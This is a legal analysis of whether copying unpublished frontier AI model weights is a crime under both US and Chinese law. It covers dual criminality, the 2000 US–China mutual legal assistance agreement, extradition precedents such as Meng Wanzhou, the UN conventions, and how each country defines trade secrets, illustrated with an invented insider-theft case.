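# Whether stealing frontier AI model weights is a crime in both the United States and China

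## What weight theft is, and the case used as an example

Weight theft means copying, without the owner's permission, the numbers that make an artificial intelligence (AI) model work. Most of the companies that train the most capable models are in the United States or China, so weights taken from a developer in one country may well end up on a server in the other. Investigators then need evidence, and perhaps suspects, from a country where they have no powers. That country may require that the conduct also be a crime under its own law before it helps, a condition called dual criminality. How well US and Chinese law match on this point depends on what weights are and how they were obtained.

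### Model weights

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. To do this, a program turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers stored in a file, adds up the results, and repeats the same kind of arithmetic on the sums many times. The stored numbers are the weights, also called parameters. Each one sets how strongly one quantity in the calculation affects another, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more.

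A program sets these numbers automatically during training, starting from random values. It runs text through the model, compares the predicted next token with the actual one, and shifts every weight very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The developer then saves the values in a file, which is the product. An engineer who opens the file sees unlabeled numbers, and could not write them down from memory or work them out again without repeating the training.

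That repetition makes a copy valuable. The research organisation RAND (2024) estimated that training GPT-4, a model by the US company OpenAI, took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the type of chip that does the arithmetic). It cited reported training costs of 78 million dollars for GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Costs have since risen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, so GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

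Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. According to RAND, the thief still needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan that specifies which numbers the program multiplies together. A skilled engineer might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. With both, the thief can use the model without terms of service or monitoring by the developer. The safety report also warns that thieves lack the reputational, legal and commercial reasons that push developers to deploy their models with some care.

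Some developers publish their model weights. John Villasenor, a professor of law and engineering, told a committee of the US Congress that a company may call its model "open" after releasing the weights while withholding the training data, source code and methods. His testimony, *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race* (Villasenor, 2025), places most models somewhere between fully open and fully closed. Once a developer has published a set of weights, guarding any particular copy achieves nothing, as RAND also observes, so this report considers only the theft of weights that the developer has kept private.

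### Why the owner still has the file

The older law of theft developed around movable things such as coins, cloth and cattle. Under English common law, from which American law descends, theft meant taking and carrying away someone's property with the intent to deprive them of it permanently. Copying a file does not fit that definition, because the developer still has its own copy and can keep using it to run its chatbot.

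The developer loses its position as the only holder of the weights. The loss is real, because a rival can now sell the same abilities without having paid for them, but a rule about carrying things off does not describe it. Returning a stolen car more or less makes its owner whole, but police who seize a drive with stolen weights on it cannot show that it held the last copy.

Lawmakers have since written offences that fit information better, an early example being the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Its definition of a trade secret, which Villasenor quotes, covers information "whether tangible or intangible", regardless of whether or how anyone has stored it. Whether weights meet the rest of that definition, or its Chinese counterpart, is a separate question.

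### Why two countries' laws come in

Criminal law is mostly territorial, meaning that a state punishes what people do on its soil. Many states also claim power over some acts abroad, but their police cannot arrest a suspect or search a server in another country without that country's consent. A theft of weights can easily cross a border. Someone may copy the weights in California and use them in Shenzhen, so that the access logs that prove the copying are in the United States and the servers that prove the use are in China.

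So the same chain of events can break the laws of two countries, and each can investigate only part of it without help. If the people who copied the file have left the developer's country, or never entered it, that country may have a strong case but no defendant to try. The country where they are may have little interest in prosecuting them, and its criminal code may define the conduct differently or not cover all of it.

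### Four kinds of conduct

Someone with no right to a model's weights can get them, or the abilities that come with them, in four ways. The criminal law of either country may treat each way differently.

The simplest form of weight theft is insider copying, in which an employee or contractor with lawful access to the weights takes a copy out of the company. RAND notes that most work with a model does not require unrestricted access to the complete file, so developers can put copy-resistant interfaces between their staff and the weights. It is hard to tell from outside how many do this. According to the safety report, some developers have committed to securing their weights against insiders and cybercrime syndicates, while others have made no public security commitments.

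In an outside intrusion, someone with no right to access the developer's systems gets in, for example with a stolen password or through a software flaw, and copies the file. RAND sorts such attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and insists on including priority operations by nation-states, which discussions of company security often leave out. Intrusion and insider copying can overlap, as when an employee sells a password to a hacker.

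In knowing receipt, a person or company that took no part in the copying accepts or runs the weights, knowing they were stolen. The recipient may never touch the developer's computers or leave home. The recipient's knowledge matters most. A firm that downloads a model from a public website, with no hint that it was stolen, does the same physical act as a firm that knowingly buys the file from a thief, but few people would judge the two alike.

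The last way to copy a model is distillation, which means sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. US law-enforcement and intelligence officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this to American models, according to *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026). Strictly speaking, distillation is not weight theft, since the weights stay with the developer. It belongs beside the other three because it can give the copier part of the same advantage, and because public argument about "stealing" AI models often doesn't distinguish among the four.

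Any of the four may serve a company or a state. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, OpenAI warns its staff in training sessions about both competitors and state-sponsored actors, and employees at Google and at Anthropic, another leading US developer, have had similar warnings. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, a stranger with a child befriends an employee over several visits to a playground and turns out to be a spy. The employee would have no way of knowing who was paying the stranger, and a prosecutor might struggle to prove it later. The answer matters because the Economic Espionage Act has one offence for theft that benefits a foreign government and another for theft with a commercial purpose.

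### An invented case

The following case is fiction, and its numbers are round.

A developer in the United States has spent 100 million dollars training a model with one trillion parameters and has not released the weights. At two bytes per parameter, the weights make a file of about two terabytes. One of the developer's engineers, whose work requires access to the file and whose contract forbids taking it out of the company, copies it and passes it to a company in China. The managers there know where it came from. They load it onto their own servers and run the model.

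Every part of this case is technically plausible. The training cost lies between the figures RAND cited for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and below what the safety report gives for closed models today. The two-terabyte file fits on a pocket-sized drive. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours. The engineer could shorten that by storing each number in half a byte, which would cut the file to 500 gigabytes but make the model somewhat less accurate. RAND does expect theft of very large files to be easier to notice and stop, whereas an engineer can memorize the architecture.

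The Chinese company needs little hardware to run the model compared with the thousands of GPU-years used to train GPT-4. To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the memory of AI chips. The weights fit on 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and four servers with eight chips each leave some room for the working data.

The example case involves two of the four kinds of conduct. The engineer, an insider, copies the weights in the United States, and the company knowingly receives them in China. The company is private and acts for its own profit. Any involvement by the Chinese state would be an additional fact that someone would have to prove.

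Two variants change the facts. In the intrusion variant, the engineer is not involved. An outsider working from China breaks into the developer's network over the internet, copies the same file and gives it to the same company. The developer and its computers are in the United States, but nobody who took part in the theft has ever been there.

In the reversed variant, the developer is Chinese, its engineer copies the weights in China, and a company in the United States receives and runs them, knowing their origin. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so this variant involves a model whose weights the developer has not published. Beijing would ask Washington for help, and an American official would ask whether the engineer's act is a crime under US law.

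### Prosecutions so far

As of mid-October 2026, no one in any country is publicly known to have been prosecuted for stealing the weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of what current models can do, so no criminal court has had to say publicly how either country's statutes apply to such a file. The safety report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of any model weights up to December 2025, though it mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

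The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no theft has happened. A theft that leaves the original in place may go unnoticed, a company that notices may prefer to keep quiet, and prosecutors can keep charges under seal until they make an arrest.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled. The clear case is LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved researchers in early 2023 and someone soon posted online. The arguable case is a model from the French developer Mistral, whose head confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. In both cases the weights got out through people the developer had chosen to give them to, which may be why the safety report does not count the leaks as thefts. No public prosecution followed either leak.

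The closest criminal cases concern other secrets. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was convicted of stealing trade secrets about the chips, systems and software of Google's AI supercomputers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* does not list weights among the stolen material. In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with planting a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights (The Times of Israel, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room*, 2026). According to Mint, his lawyer stressed that the charge falls under a federal recording statute and does not allege theft of trade secrets.

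Companies have also sued over stolen AI secrets. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former researcher, claiming that he had admitted taking secrets about its Grok model to bring to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). This is a civil suit, so nobody faces prison in it. In China, too, courts have dealt with weights as a matter of unfair competition. In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest, included a case about AI model weights in its yearly list of typical unfair-competition cases, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025). The court publishes such lists so that judges across the country apply the rules consistently.

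## How the rule of dual criminality works between the two countries

Because there is no earlier prosecution to follow, Chinese officials who received an American request for evidence in the hypothetical case might be the first people in China to decide whether stealing weights is a crime there. An agreement between the two governments and a Chinese statute on requests from any country govern what the officials may do once they have decided.

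### Grounds for refusing a request

The United States and China signed the *Agreement on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* in Beijing on 19 June 2000. The full text is in "The World and Japan" Database, a University of Tokyo collection of diplomatic documents. The agreement covers help with evidence, such as taking testimony, supplying records, locating people and carrying out searches, but not handing over suspects. A prisoner may travel to the other country to testify, but only if they consent, and that country must send them back.

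Each side has a central authority that sends and receives requests: the Attorney General (or a delegate) in the United States, and the Ministry of Justice in China. Under Article 3(1)(a), the authority that receives a request "may deny assistance" if the conduct would not be an offence under its own law. China's *Law on International Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2018) has similar wording. Its Article 14 lists the circumstances in which a foreign request "may be refused", and the first is that the act would not be a crime under Chinese law.

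When one country asks the other for evidence, the requested country may refuse if its own law does not punish the conduct under investigation, but it does not have to. For example, if American investigators asked for a Chinese company's payment records in a case about conduct that is not a crime in China, the Chinese authorities could either refuse or send the records. Even when the conduct is a crime in both countries, the requested country can still refuse for other reasons, including security, sovereignty and the political character of the case.

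The 2000 Agreement also requires the requested side to consult the other, before refusing, about whether it could help on certain conditions. If it still refuses, it must give its reasons. Under the 2018 Assistance Law, the Ministry of Justice checks the form of a request and passes it to the competent body, which may be the police ministry, the highest prosecution office or the Ministry of State Security, among others. That body can refuse all or part of the request. If it concluded that the engineer's copying would be a crime in China but the company's use of the file would not, it could help with evidence about the copying and decline the rest.

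Article 1(3) of the 2000 Agreement gives private parties no right to obtain evidence through it or to block a request, so the developer cannot force Beijing to act and the suspects cannot use the Agreement to stop it. In *The Past, Present, and Future of United States-China Mutual Legal Assistance*, Scolaro (2019) attributes the thin research on the Agreement to a lack of transparency and few notable cases, and notes that no outside body enforces it. There is therefore little public evidence of how often either country has refused help because there was no matching offence, or has helped without one.

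### An agreed category for weight theft

Article 3(1)(a) also lets the two governments agree to help each other with "a particular offense, or category of offenses" whether or not the conduct is criminal in both countries. No such agreement on weight theft is public. The article requires no particular form for one, and the two governments can also amend the Agreement itself in writing at any time.

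The governments would have to describe the category by conduct. "Copying unpublished model weights without the owner's permission" would cover both the engineer and the outside hacker in the intrusion variant. It would not cover the managers of the Chinese company, who copied nothing from the developer, unless the governments also included people who accept or run a file they know was stolen. Distillation would probably be the hardest to include, because the governments would first have to agree that it is wrong.

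Once the category existed, neither country could refuse a request within it on the ground that its own law did not make the conduct a crime. American prosecutors could ask for the company's server records without first showing that running a stolen model is an offence under Chinese law. The other grounds for refusal would remain. The category would not make anything a crime, so if Chinese law did not punish the managers' conduct, China could not prosecute them even while its officials gathered evidence against them for an American trial. A government might well prefer to change its criminal law before agreeing to such a category.

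### Searches in the United States

Dual criminality is a strict requirement for searches in the United States. Under 18 U.S.C. section 3512, a 2009 statute under which federal judges act on foreign requests for evidence, a judge may issue a search warrant only if the foreign offence involves conduct that would carry more than one year in prison if committed in the United States. The text on govinfo, the US government's archive of official documents, has the same wording as a 2026 copy of the US Code, PolicyRisk's *Title 18 Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

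Dual criminality matters in the reverse case, where Beijing might ask for a search of the American company's offices and a copy of the file. The judge would have to determine the maximum sentence if the same thing had happened to an American developer. That maximum would have to be more than one year. The offence can come from state or federal law, so a gap in the Economic Espionage Act or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would not by itself rule out the search. If the judge found no sufficiently serious offence, the Justice Department could still consider other kinds of help, such as a voluntary interview.

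Even if the two countries agreed on a category for weight theft, section 3512 would still apply to searches in the United States, because Article 14 of the 2000 Agreement commits each side to carry out searches only "insofar as national law permits". At least for searches, the category would help American requests to China more than Chinese requests to the United States, because Article 14 of China's 2018 Assistance Law sets no minimum sentence.

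### Comparing conduct

A requested state could apply the dual criminality test by checking whether the elements of the two offences match, or by asking whether the alleged facts would be a crime under its own law. The second method is the usual one. The choice of method makes a large practical difference for model weights, because no two countries are likely to define theft of information in the same words.

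The US Supreme Court set out the American position in *Collins v. Loisel* (1922). British India sought the extradition of Collins, who was found in Louisiana, for getting a valuable pearl button from a seller in Bombay by lying about his wealth and about the draft, a written order for payment, that he gave in exchange. The Indian charge was cheating, while the Louisiana offence was obtaining property by false pretenses. The Court held that it was enough for the particular act to be criminal in both places, even if the crimes differed in name and scope of liability.

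Both texts on evidence fit this approach, since Article 3(1)(a) of the 2000 Agreement concerns "conduct" and Article 14(1) of the 2018 Assistance Law concerns "the act". So an American request that cited the Economic Espionage Act would not fail merely because China has no statute of that name or its Criminal Law divides up trade-secret theft differently. To allow the comparison, Article 4 of the Agreement requires the request to include a summary of the facts, the legal provisions and the possible punishments.

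### Moving the facts to the other country

To apply the test, an official or judge asks whether the conduct would be a crime if it had happened in their own country. It is not always clear which facts of the case should be transferred to that hypothetical. The best-known recent dispute about this concerned Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, whom Canadian police arrested in Vancouver in December 2018 at the request of the United States.

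American prosecutors alleged that in 2013 Meng Wanzhou had misled an executive of the bank HSBC about Huawei's control of Skycom, a company doing business in Iran. They said that by continuing to serve Huawei, the bank risked penalties for breaking US sanctions. Under Canadian law, fraud requires both dishonesty and a loss or risk of loss. Meng's lawyers pointed out that Canada no longer had sanctions of this kind against Iran. They argued that if the meeting and the bank had been in Canada, the alleged lie would not have put the bank at risk of any loss.

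In May 2020 Associate Chief Justice Heather Holmes of the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled against Meng in *United States v. Meng*, but she also rejected one of the Canadian government's two arguments (Lim, 2020, *Canadian Judge Dismisses Meng Wanzhou's Application to End Extradition Hearings*). The government had claimed that the lie was enough for fraud because it kept HSBC from judging its client properly. Holmes replied that a lie is not fraud unless it creates a real risk of loss, and she found no such risk in the evidence apart from the American sanctions. The case therefore depended on whether she could take the sanctions into account.

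The extradition judge in Meng's case decided that she could consider American sanctions. She reasoned that if someone in Canada lied to an American bank and so exposed it to American penalties, a Canadian court could try that person for fraud, and it would look at American law to understand the bank's risk. She saw no reason for an extradition judge to ignore what a trial judge could consider. She also found that Meng's method separated the facts from one another and obscured the alleged wrong, which was lying to a bank in a way that put it in danger. The sanctions explained the danger, but whether the conduct was fraud was still a question of Canadian law.

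Holmes relied on a 1905 Canadian perjury case, which is unrelated to the pearl button case, though both involved someone named Collins. The man had sworn a false statement in California before an officer who had no authority to take oaths in Canada. The judge reasoned that when a court imagines the accused in Canada, it must also bring along his surroundings, including the local institutions and the laws that gave his acts their legal character, but not the foreign law that defines the crime. The Meng ruling also cites a tax case in which Canadian courts were willing to use Germany's definition of income as background, since the alleged wrong was evading whatever tax was due.

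Holmes acknowledged earlier authority that there is no bright line between a crime and its legal background. Meng's lawyers argued that considering background laws could bring in policies offensive to Canadian values, such as slavery laws. Holmes answered that sanctions were nothing like slavery, and that the justice minister must refuse to surrender anyone when surrender would be unjust or oppressive.

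The Canadian judge's reasoning does not bind American or Chinese officials, but it is a useful guide to the invented case. A Chinese official would imagine that the developer, the engineer and the computers were in China. The official would still consider the engineer's contract and the company's access rules, because they show what the engineer had permission to do, but would set aside the American definition of a trade secret, because it is part of the American crime. Whether criminal law protects the weights as a secret would then depend only on Chinese law, even if an American court had already decided the question under American law.

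The recipient's nationality is harder to transpose. In the actual case, the file goes from an American developer to a company abroad. If the Chinese official treats every person and company in the case as Chinese, the recipient becomes a domestic rival. If the official instead preserves the relationship between them, a Chinese developer loses its weights to a foreign company, and Article 219-1 of the Criminal Law, on stealing or supplying trade secrets for parties outside China, becomes relevant alongside Article 219. Holmes looked for the essence of the conduct, and on that approach the second version seems closer to what happened. An American official faces a similar choice in the reversed variant when deciding what counts as a foreign government.

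Section 3512 expressly requires an American judge to treat the conduct as if it had occurred in the United States. Article 3(1)(a) and Article 14(1) have no such wording. An official unwilling to help could argue that copying a file in California breaks no Chinese law because it happened in California. Neither article rules out that reading, although it would make the rule nearly useless, since requests for help normally concern conduct in the requesting country.

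### Handing over suspects

Dual criminality is normally a strict condition for extradition. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, and China's extradition law of 2000 forbids surrendering Chinese nationals to any country. If the engineer had moved to Shenzhen, the 2000 Agreement might help American prosecutors get a witness statement or a bank record, but it would give them no way to have the engineer extradited. The US Justice Department's list of cases, *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* (2021), includes two hackers living in China whom a grand jury indicted in July 2020 for breaking into hundreds of victims' systems. Both were still wanted when the department published the list.

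Dual criminality has mattered for extradition only when a suspect traveled to a third country. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, went to Belgium in 2018, where police arrested him at the request of the United States. Belgium extradited him that October, and in November 2021 an American jury convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and trade-secret theft. According to the Justice Department, he was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. The dual criminality test in his case compared American and Belgian law, so whether Chinese law would have punished him did not affect the result.

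The same would be true of the managers in the invented case. While they stayed in China, a perfect match between American and Chinese law would not be enough to bring them before an American court. If they flew to Brussels, they could be arrested there even if the two countries' laws did not match at all. An American prosecutor choosing where to have them arrested would therefore need to know how the law of the country they were visiting treats someone who knowingly receives a stolen file.

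A finding of dual criminality does not guarantee surrender. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on the Supreme Court of British Columbia decision on double criminality* (2020) described the Meng ruling as one step in a longer process. The court had decided only that the alleged conduct could, as a matter of law, amount to fraud in Canada. It still had to consider whether the evidence was sufficient and whether the proceedings were an abuse of process, as Meng claimed, and Canada's justice minister would have made the final decision. Meng was never surrendered. In September 2021 she reached a deferred prosecution agreement with the US Justice Department, which suspended the charges on conditions, and she went home. She had spent nearly three years under house arrest, according to the introduction to Jiang's *Meng Wanzhou Surely Won't Be the Last*.

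China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, in response to Meng Wanzhou's arrest and released them when she returned. If the United States asked a government to arrest the managers of a Chinese AI company, that government would probably take this into account, however its courts ruled on dual criminality.

### The organized-crime convention

Both countries are parties to the 2000 UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime. Besides the offences it lists, the convention covers any "serious crime", meaning an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, if the crime crosses borders and involves an organized criminal group. Such a group needs at least three people who act together over a period of time for a financial or other material benefit. The engineer and two managers who planned the theft together might qualify, but an engineer who sold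 the file once to a single buyer would not.

The four-year threshold is hard to apply to trade secrets because, in China, the basic form of the offence in Article 219 carries at most three years, while the graver form carries up to ten. It's unclear whether a requested state should compare the threshold with the maximum for the offence as a whole or with the sentence available on the facts alleged. The graver form would be the more likely charge for a model that cost 100 million dollars to train, so this may be less of a problem for weights than for ordinary secrets.

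The convention's rule on dual criminality is also discretionary, so a state may either refuse or provide help when the conduct is not a crime under its own law. This adds little between the United States and China, because where two states already have a treaty on legal assistance, that treaty's corresponding provisions apply unless they agree otherwise. The 2000 Agreement counts as a treaty in international law, even though the United States concluded it without a vote in the Senate. United Nations' *No. 50902. United States of America and China* (2019) records its registration in the UN Treaty Series. The convention does not provide a basis for extradition between the two countries either, since the United States has declared that it will not use the convention for that purpose and relies on its bilateral treaties.

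### The cybercrime convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, would fit some weight thefts better than the organized-crime convention. It requires its parties to criminalize certain acts, including illegal access to a computer system, which covers theft by hacking. It has no trade-secret offence, so theft by an insider who was allowed to open the file might fall outside the list. But parties must also help each other collect electronic evidence, such as server logs or a file of stolen weights, for any serious crime. The four-year threshold for a serious crime is the same as in the organized-crime convention, but no organized group needs to be involved.

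The convention also lets a state refuse help if the conduct is not a crime at home, or give it anyway. It is more explicit than the 2000 Agreement about how to compare the two states' laws. Where a state requires dual criminality, the requirement is met if the underlying conduct is a crime in both states, whatever name or category each gives it. This is in effect the rule of *Collins v. Loisel*.

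States can still narrow the offences when they join. Azerbaijan, for example, criminalises illegal access only where the intruder violates security measures to obtain data, or has some other dishonest or criminal purpose. Its reservation appears in the United Nations Treaty Collection's official status record, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*. An outsider who broke into a developer's network to copy weights would easily meet that condition.

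The UN cybercrime convention is not yet in force. It needs 40 parties, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, and states can sign it in New York until 31 December 2026. In July 2026 the UN Treaty Collection listed 79 signatories, but only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam had become parties. China signed on the first day, 25 October 2025, which signals support but does not bind it to the convention's duties. A Russian prosecution official later put the number of signatories at 95, according to *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam, but the UN's July count is more reliable.

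The United States did not sign the UN Cybercrime Convention at the ceremony in Hanoi. The State Department told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, afterward that it was still reviewing the treaty. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that the negotiating states failed in January 2026 to agree on rules of procedure for the future conference of parties, mainly because of a dispute over the role of civil society groups. States will meet again in January 2027 to consider negotiating an additional protocol, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). Propp expects Russia to use the meeting to promote state control of information. Even if the convention gets the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect, American prosecutors will not be able to send China a request under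 it unless both countries ratify it.

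## Whether model weights are trade secrets under both laws

No treaty in force between the two countries makes weight theft an offence, so officials have to check whether each country's own statutes cover it. The Economic Espionage Act in the United States and Articles 219 and 219-1 of the Criminal Law in China punish the theft of trade secrets, but none of them mentions model weights. Copying weights can be a trade-secret crime in either country only if the weights count as a trade secret there.

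### The two definitions

The American definition, in 18 U.S.C. section 1839(3), applies to both criminal cases and civil suits under federal law. Congress last changed it in 2016. Before then, prosecutors had to show that the public did not generally know the information. Now they have to show that people who could profit from it, such as rival developers, did not generally know it.

Chinese criminal law no longer has its own definition of a trade secret. The legislature deleted the definition in Article 219 in an amendment that took effect on 1 March 2021, and courts now use the one in the Anti-Unfair Competition Law (AUCL). That definition has been in Article 10 since the revised AUCL took effect on 15 October 2025. Older judgments cite it as Article 9.

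Two sets of official rules explain the Chinese definition. The Supreme People's Court issued one in 2020 for civil trade-secret cases. China's market regulator (国家市场监督管理总局) issued the other, the Provisions on the Protection of Trade Secrets (*商业秘密保护规定*, 2026), as Order 126, in force since 1 June 2026. Neither governs criminal trials, but they are the most detailed official guidance on the definition, which criminal courts now also use.

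| | United States: section 1839(3) | China: AUCL Article 10, with Order 126 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of information | Financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information of any kind | Technical, operational and other commercial information |
| Secrecy | Others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means | People in the field do not generally know it and cannot easily obtain it |
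| Value | Independent economic value, actual or potential, that comes from secrecy | Commercial value, actual or potential |
| Protection | The owner has taken reasonable measures | The right holder has taken reasonable measures suited to the secret's nature and value |

*人工智能行业企业商业秘密保护指南* (2024), a guide to trade secrets for AI companies from Shanghai's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局), calls the American and Chinese definitions broadly similar. They differ slightly on value. Section 1839(3) protects information only if its value comes from being secret. The 2020 rules have the same condition, but Order 126 does not repeat it. A defendant in the United States could make only a weak argument that a model's value comes from how well it answers questions, which would not change if everyone had the file. The developer can charge for those answers only while its rivals have to train or license a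 model of their own.

### Numbers as information

Section 1839(3) covers technical information in any form and gives programs, codes, formulas and compilations as examples. It does not require that a person be able to understand the information. Nobody at the developer can say what most of the trillion numbers in the example file mean, but the same is true of many long tables of measurements. A prosecutor would not need to decide whether weights are a program, a formula or a compilation, because those are only examples and weights are technical information.

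The Chinese rules come closer to naming weights. The 2020 rules list algorithms, data and computer programs as technical information, and Article 5 of Order 126 adds code. Weights fit most naturally under data. The Shanghai guide, which is not binding, lists "model architecture and parameters" among its examples of information that an AI company may protect.

Chinese courts have already protected related kinds of information. Wu Lili and Zheng Tianyu, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, review three cases in *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* (2026). One concerns a recommendation algorithm that selects the articles an app shows each user. The developer of a rival app, whose research team overlapped with the claimant's, argued that the algorithm used only published models. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court replied that the claimant had tested as many as ten thousand algorithms to find the best selection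 and ranking, and held that the result was a trade secret. According to Wu and Zheng, this was the first Chinese case to protect an algorithm as a trade secret.

A case about industrial compressors may be a better analogy for weights, because it involved numerical data that was useless without a particular program. Two employees of a compressor manufacturer helped set up a competitor, which obtained the manufacturer's data on impellers, the rotating parts of a compressor, and the software that used the data. The first court awarded 25 million yuan for the data. According to China IP Law Update, the Supreme People's Court found that the data and software could not be used separately, held that the competitor had infringed both, and raised the award to about 166 million yuan. Weights depend on software in much the same way, since a program has to load them and do the arithmetic.

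### Secrecy and value

The weights in the example case would probably pass the secrecy test in both countries. The developer has not published them, and paying customers see only the model's answers. A rival could not easily recreate the weights by repeating the training, because even if it had the same data and spent another 100 million dollars, it would start from different random values and end up with a different file. For the same reason, an expert who found the same weights on the Chinese company's servers could almost entirely rule out coincidence.

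Publishing a paper about a model's architecture or training data doesn't make its weights public. Under Chinese law, a combination can be secret even if its parts are known. In a case about purifying a protein called PR3, the defendants pointed to publications that disclosed parts of the claimant's method. The Supreme People's Court held that these separate disclosures did not make the complete sequence of steps, reagents and settings known to the public, and it upheld an award of 1.8 million yuan. The claimant was a New Zealand company, and according to China IP Law Update the court chose the case partly as an example of equal protection for secrets created abroad. An American developer's weights should get the same protection.

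Commercial value is even easier to establish. Under Article 7 of Order 126, it includes shorter development time, lower costs and new users, all of which the managers in Shenzhen would get from the file. The article also covers intermediate results and data from failed experiments, so a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, would probably still qualify as a trade secret. American law covers potential value, so the result should be the same. It is harder to determine how much a given file is worth, which matters for the thresholds that turn an infringement into a crime.

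### Reasonable protection

Article 9 of Order 126 lists measures that count as protection, including confidentiality agreements, restricted rooms, encryption, limits on copying, and logs of what remote workers do. An owner does not need all of them. The developer in the example had at least a contract forbidding the engineer to take the file out of the company. The engineer's job required access to the file, and neither country expects an owner to keep a secret from the people who work on it.

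American courts have accepted fairly ordinary security measures in criminal cases. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer, for economic espionage for China. Boeing had not kept the documents under lock and key, but the court found it sufficient that the company had guards who checked identification, trained its staff not to share documents, and had them sign confidentiality agreements.

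Weights may have to be protected against much stronger attackers. RAND did not think in 2024 that a developer could reliably keep out the most capable states. If the law required that, no developer's weights would be a trade secret, and stealing them would not be trade secret theft. In *E. I. duPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970), a civil case under Texas law, two photographers had been hired to take aerial pictures of a half-built DuPont chemical plant. The court held that DuPont did not have to go to the enormous expense of putting a roof over the construction site.

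The 2020 Chinese rules support the same conclusion. They accept listed measures that would be enough to prevent a leak "in normal circumstances", and an operation by a foreign intelligence service is not a normal circumstance. But Article 9 of Order 126 also takes the secret's value into account, so a developer that protected a 100-million-dollar file no better than its routine office files would probably fall short. The Shanghai guide recommends more measures for larger companies. For a small firm, it suggests confidentiality agreements, individual accounts and antivirus software. For a medium-sized firm, it adds two-factor authentication, isolated networks and servers that record every administrator's actions. For a large firm, it recommends remote terminals that let staff view secrets but not download them.

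A company that trains frontier models would probably have to meet the higher standard, even if it has few employees. It knows that states want its weights, and a defence lawyer could quote its public statements about the danger. If it had promised to limit access to the weights but let hundreds of employees copy them freely, that broken promise would be stronger evidence against it than the success of the attack. No court in either country is publicly known to have decided how secure a frontier model's weights must be, but a developer that protected its weights as its competitors do would probably meet the standard.

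### Released and leaked weights

Weights that a developer has published are not a trade secret in either country. Shao Yongle, a doctoral researcher in law at Nanjing University, makes this point about Chinese law in *欧盟人工智能大模型的知识产权保护路径及中国方案* (2025), an article on the protection of large models. But publication affects only the version published. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 but not those of GPT-3, which could not be recovered from the GPT-2 file.

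Another case that Wu and Zheng review shows how strictly a court may treat publication. A company had collected 1,505 hours of spoken Mandarin for training speech recognition, and a competitor offered 200 hours of it as a free download. The first court held that the competitor had infringed a trade secret. The appeal court found that the owner had earlier published a way to download the same 200 hours on its own website, so they were no longer secret. It still ruled against the competitor, but under the AUCL's general rule against dishonest competition rather than for taking a trade secret.

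A leak is different because the owner did not choose it. Under Article 6 of Order 126, secrecy depends on what people in the field knew at the time of the alleged infringement, so an engineer who copied secret weights in March would not benefit if someone posted them online in June. A case against people who downloaded them in July would be harder, because anyone with an internet connection could have had the file by then, and a defendant in either country could argue that no secret was left to take. The LLaMA leak raises a further problem because many researchers already held the weights with Meta's permission. Sharing a secret with people who promise to protect it does not in itself end secrecy, but the more copies there are, the harder it is to show that the owner kept control.

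### Private versions of open models

Many companies download a model whose weights are public and continue training it on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. If $W$ is the published set of weights and $W'$ the private one, then $W' = W + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ contains the change to each weight. Someone who steals $W'$ can subtract $W$ to get $\Delta$, so the secret is the same whether the company stores the complete model or only the changes.

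Both laws can protect $\Delta$. Under Order 126, information produced by improving or processing public information can still be secret. The leading Chinese case, also from Wu and Zheng's note, concerned software that recognized where a reader's fingertip was pointing. The developer's chief technology officer left to set up a competitor, which three core researchers joined. The competitor said it had built its product from open-source code. The Supreme People's Court ruled against it on 25 December 2025, holding that the main difficulty lay in combining such code into an initial model and then training it on a large amount of data. The secrets in the case were the training code and nearly a million labelled images, not the resulting weights, but the same reasoning would apply to weights produced by that work.

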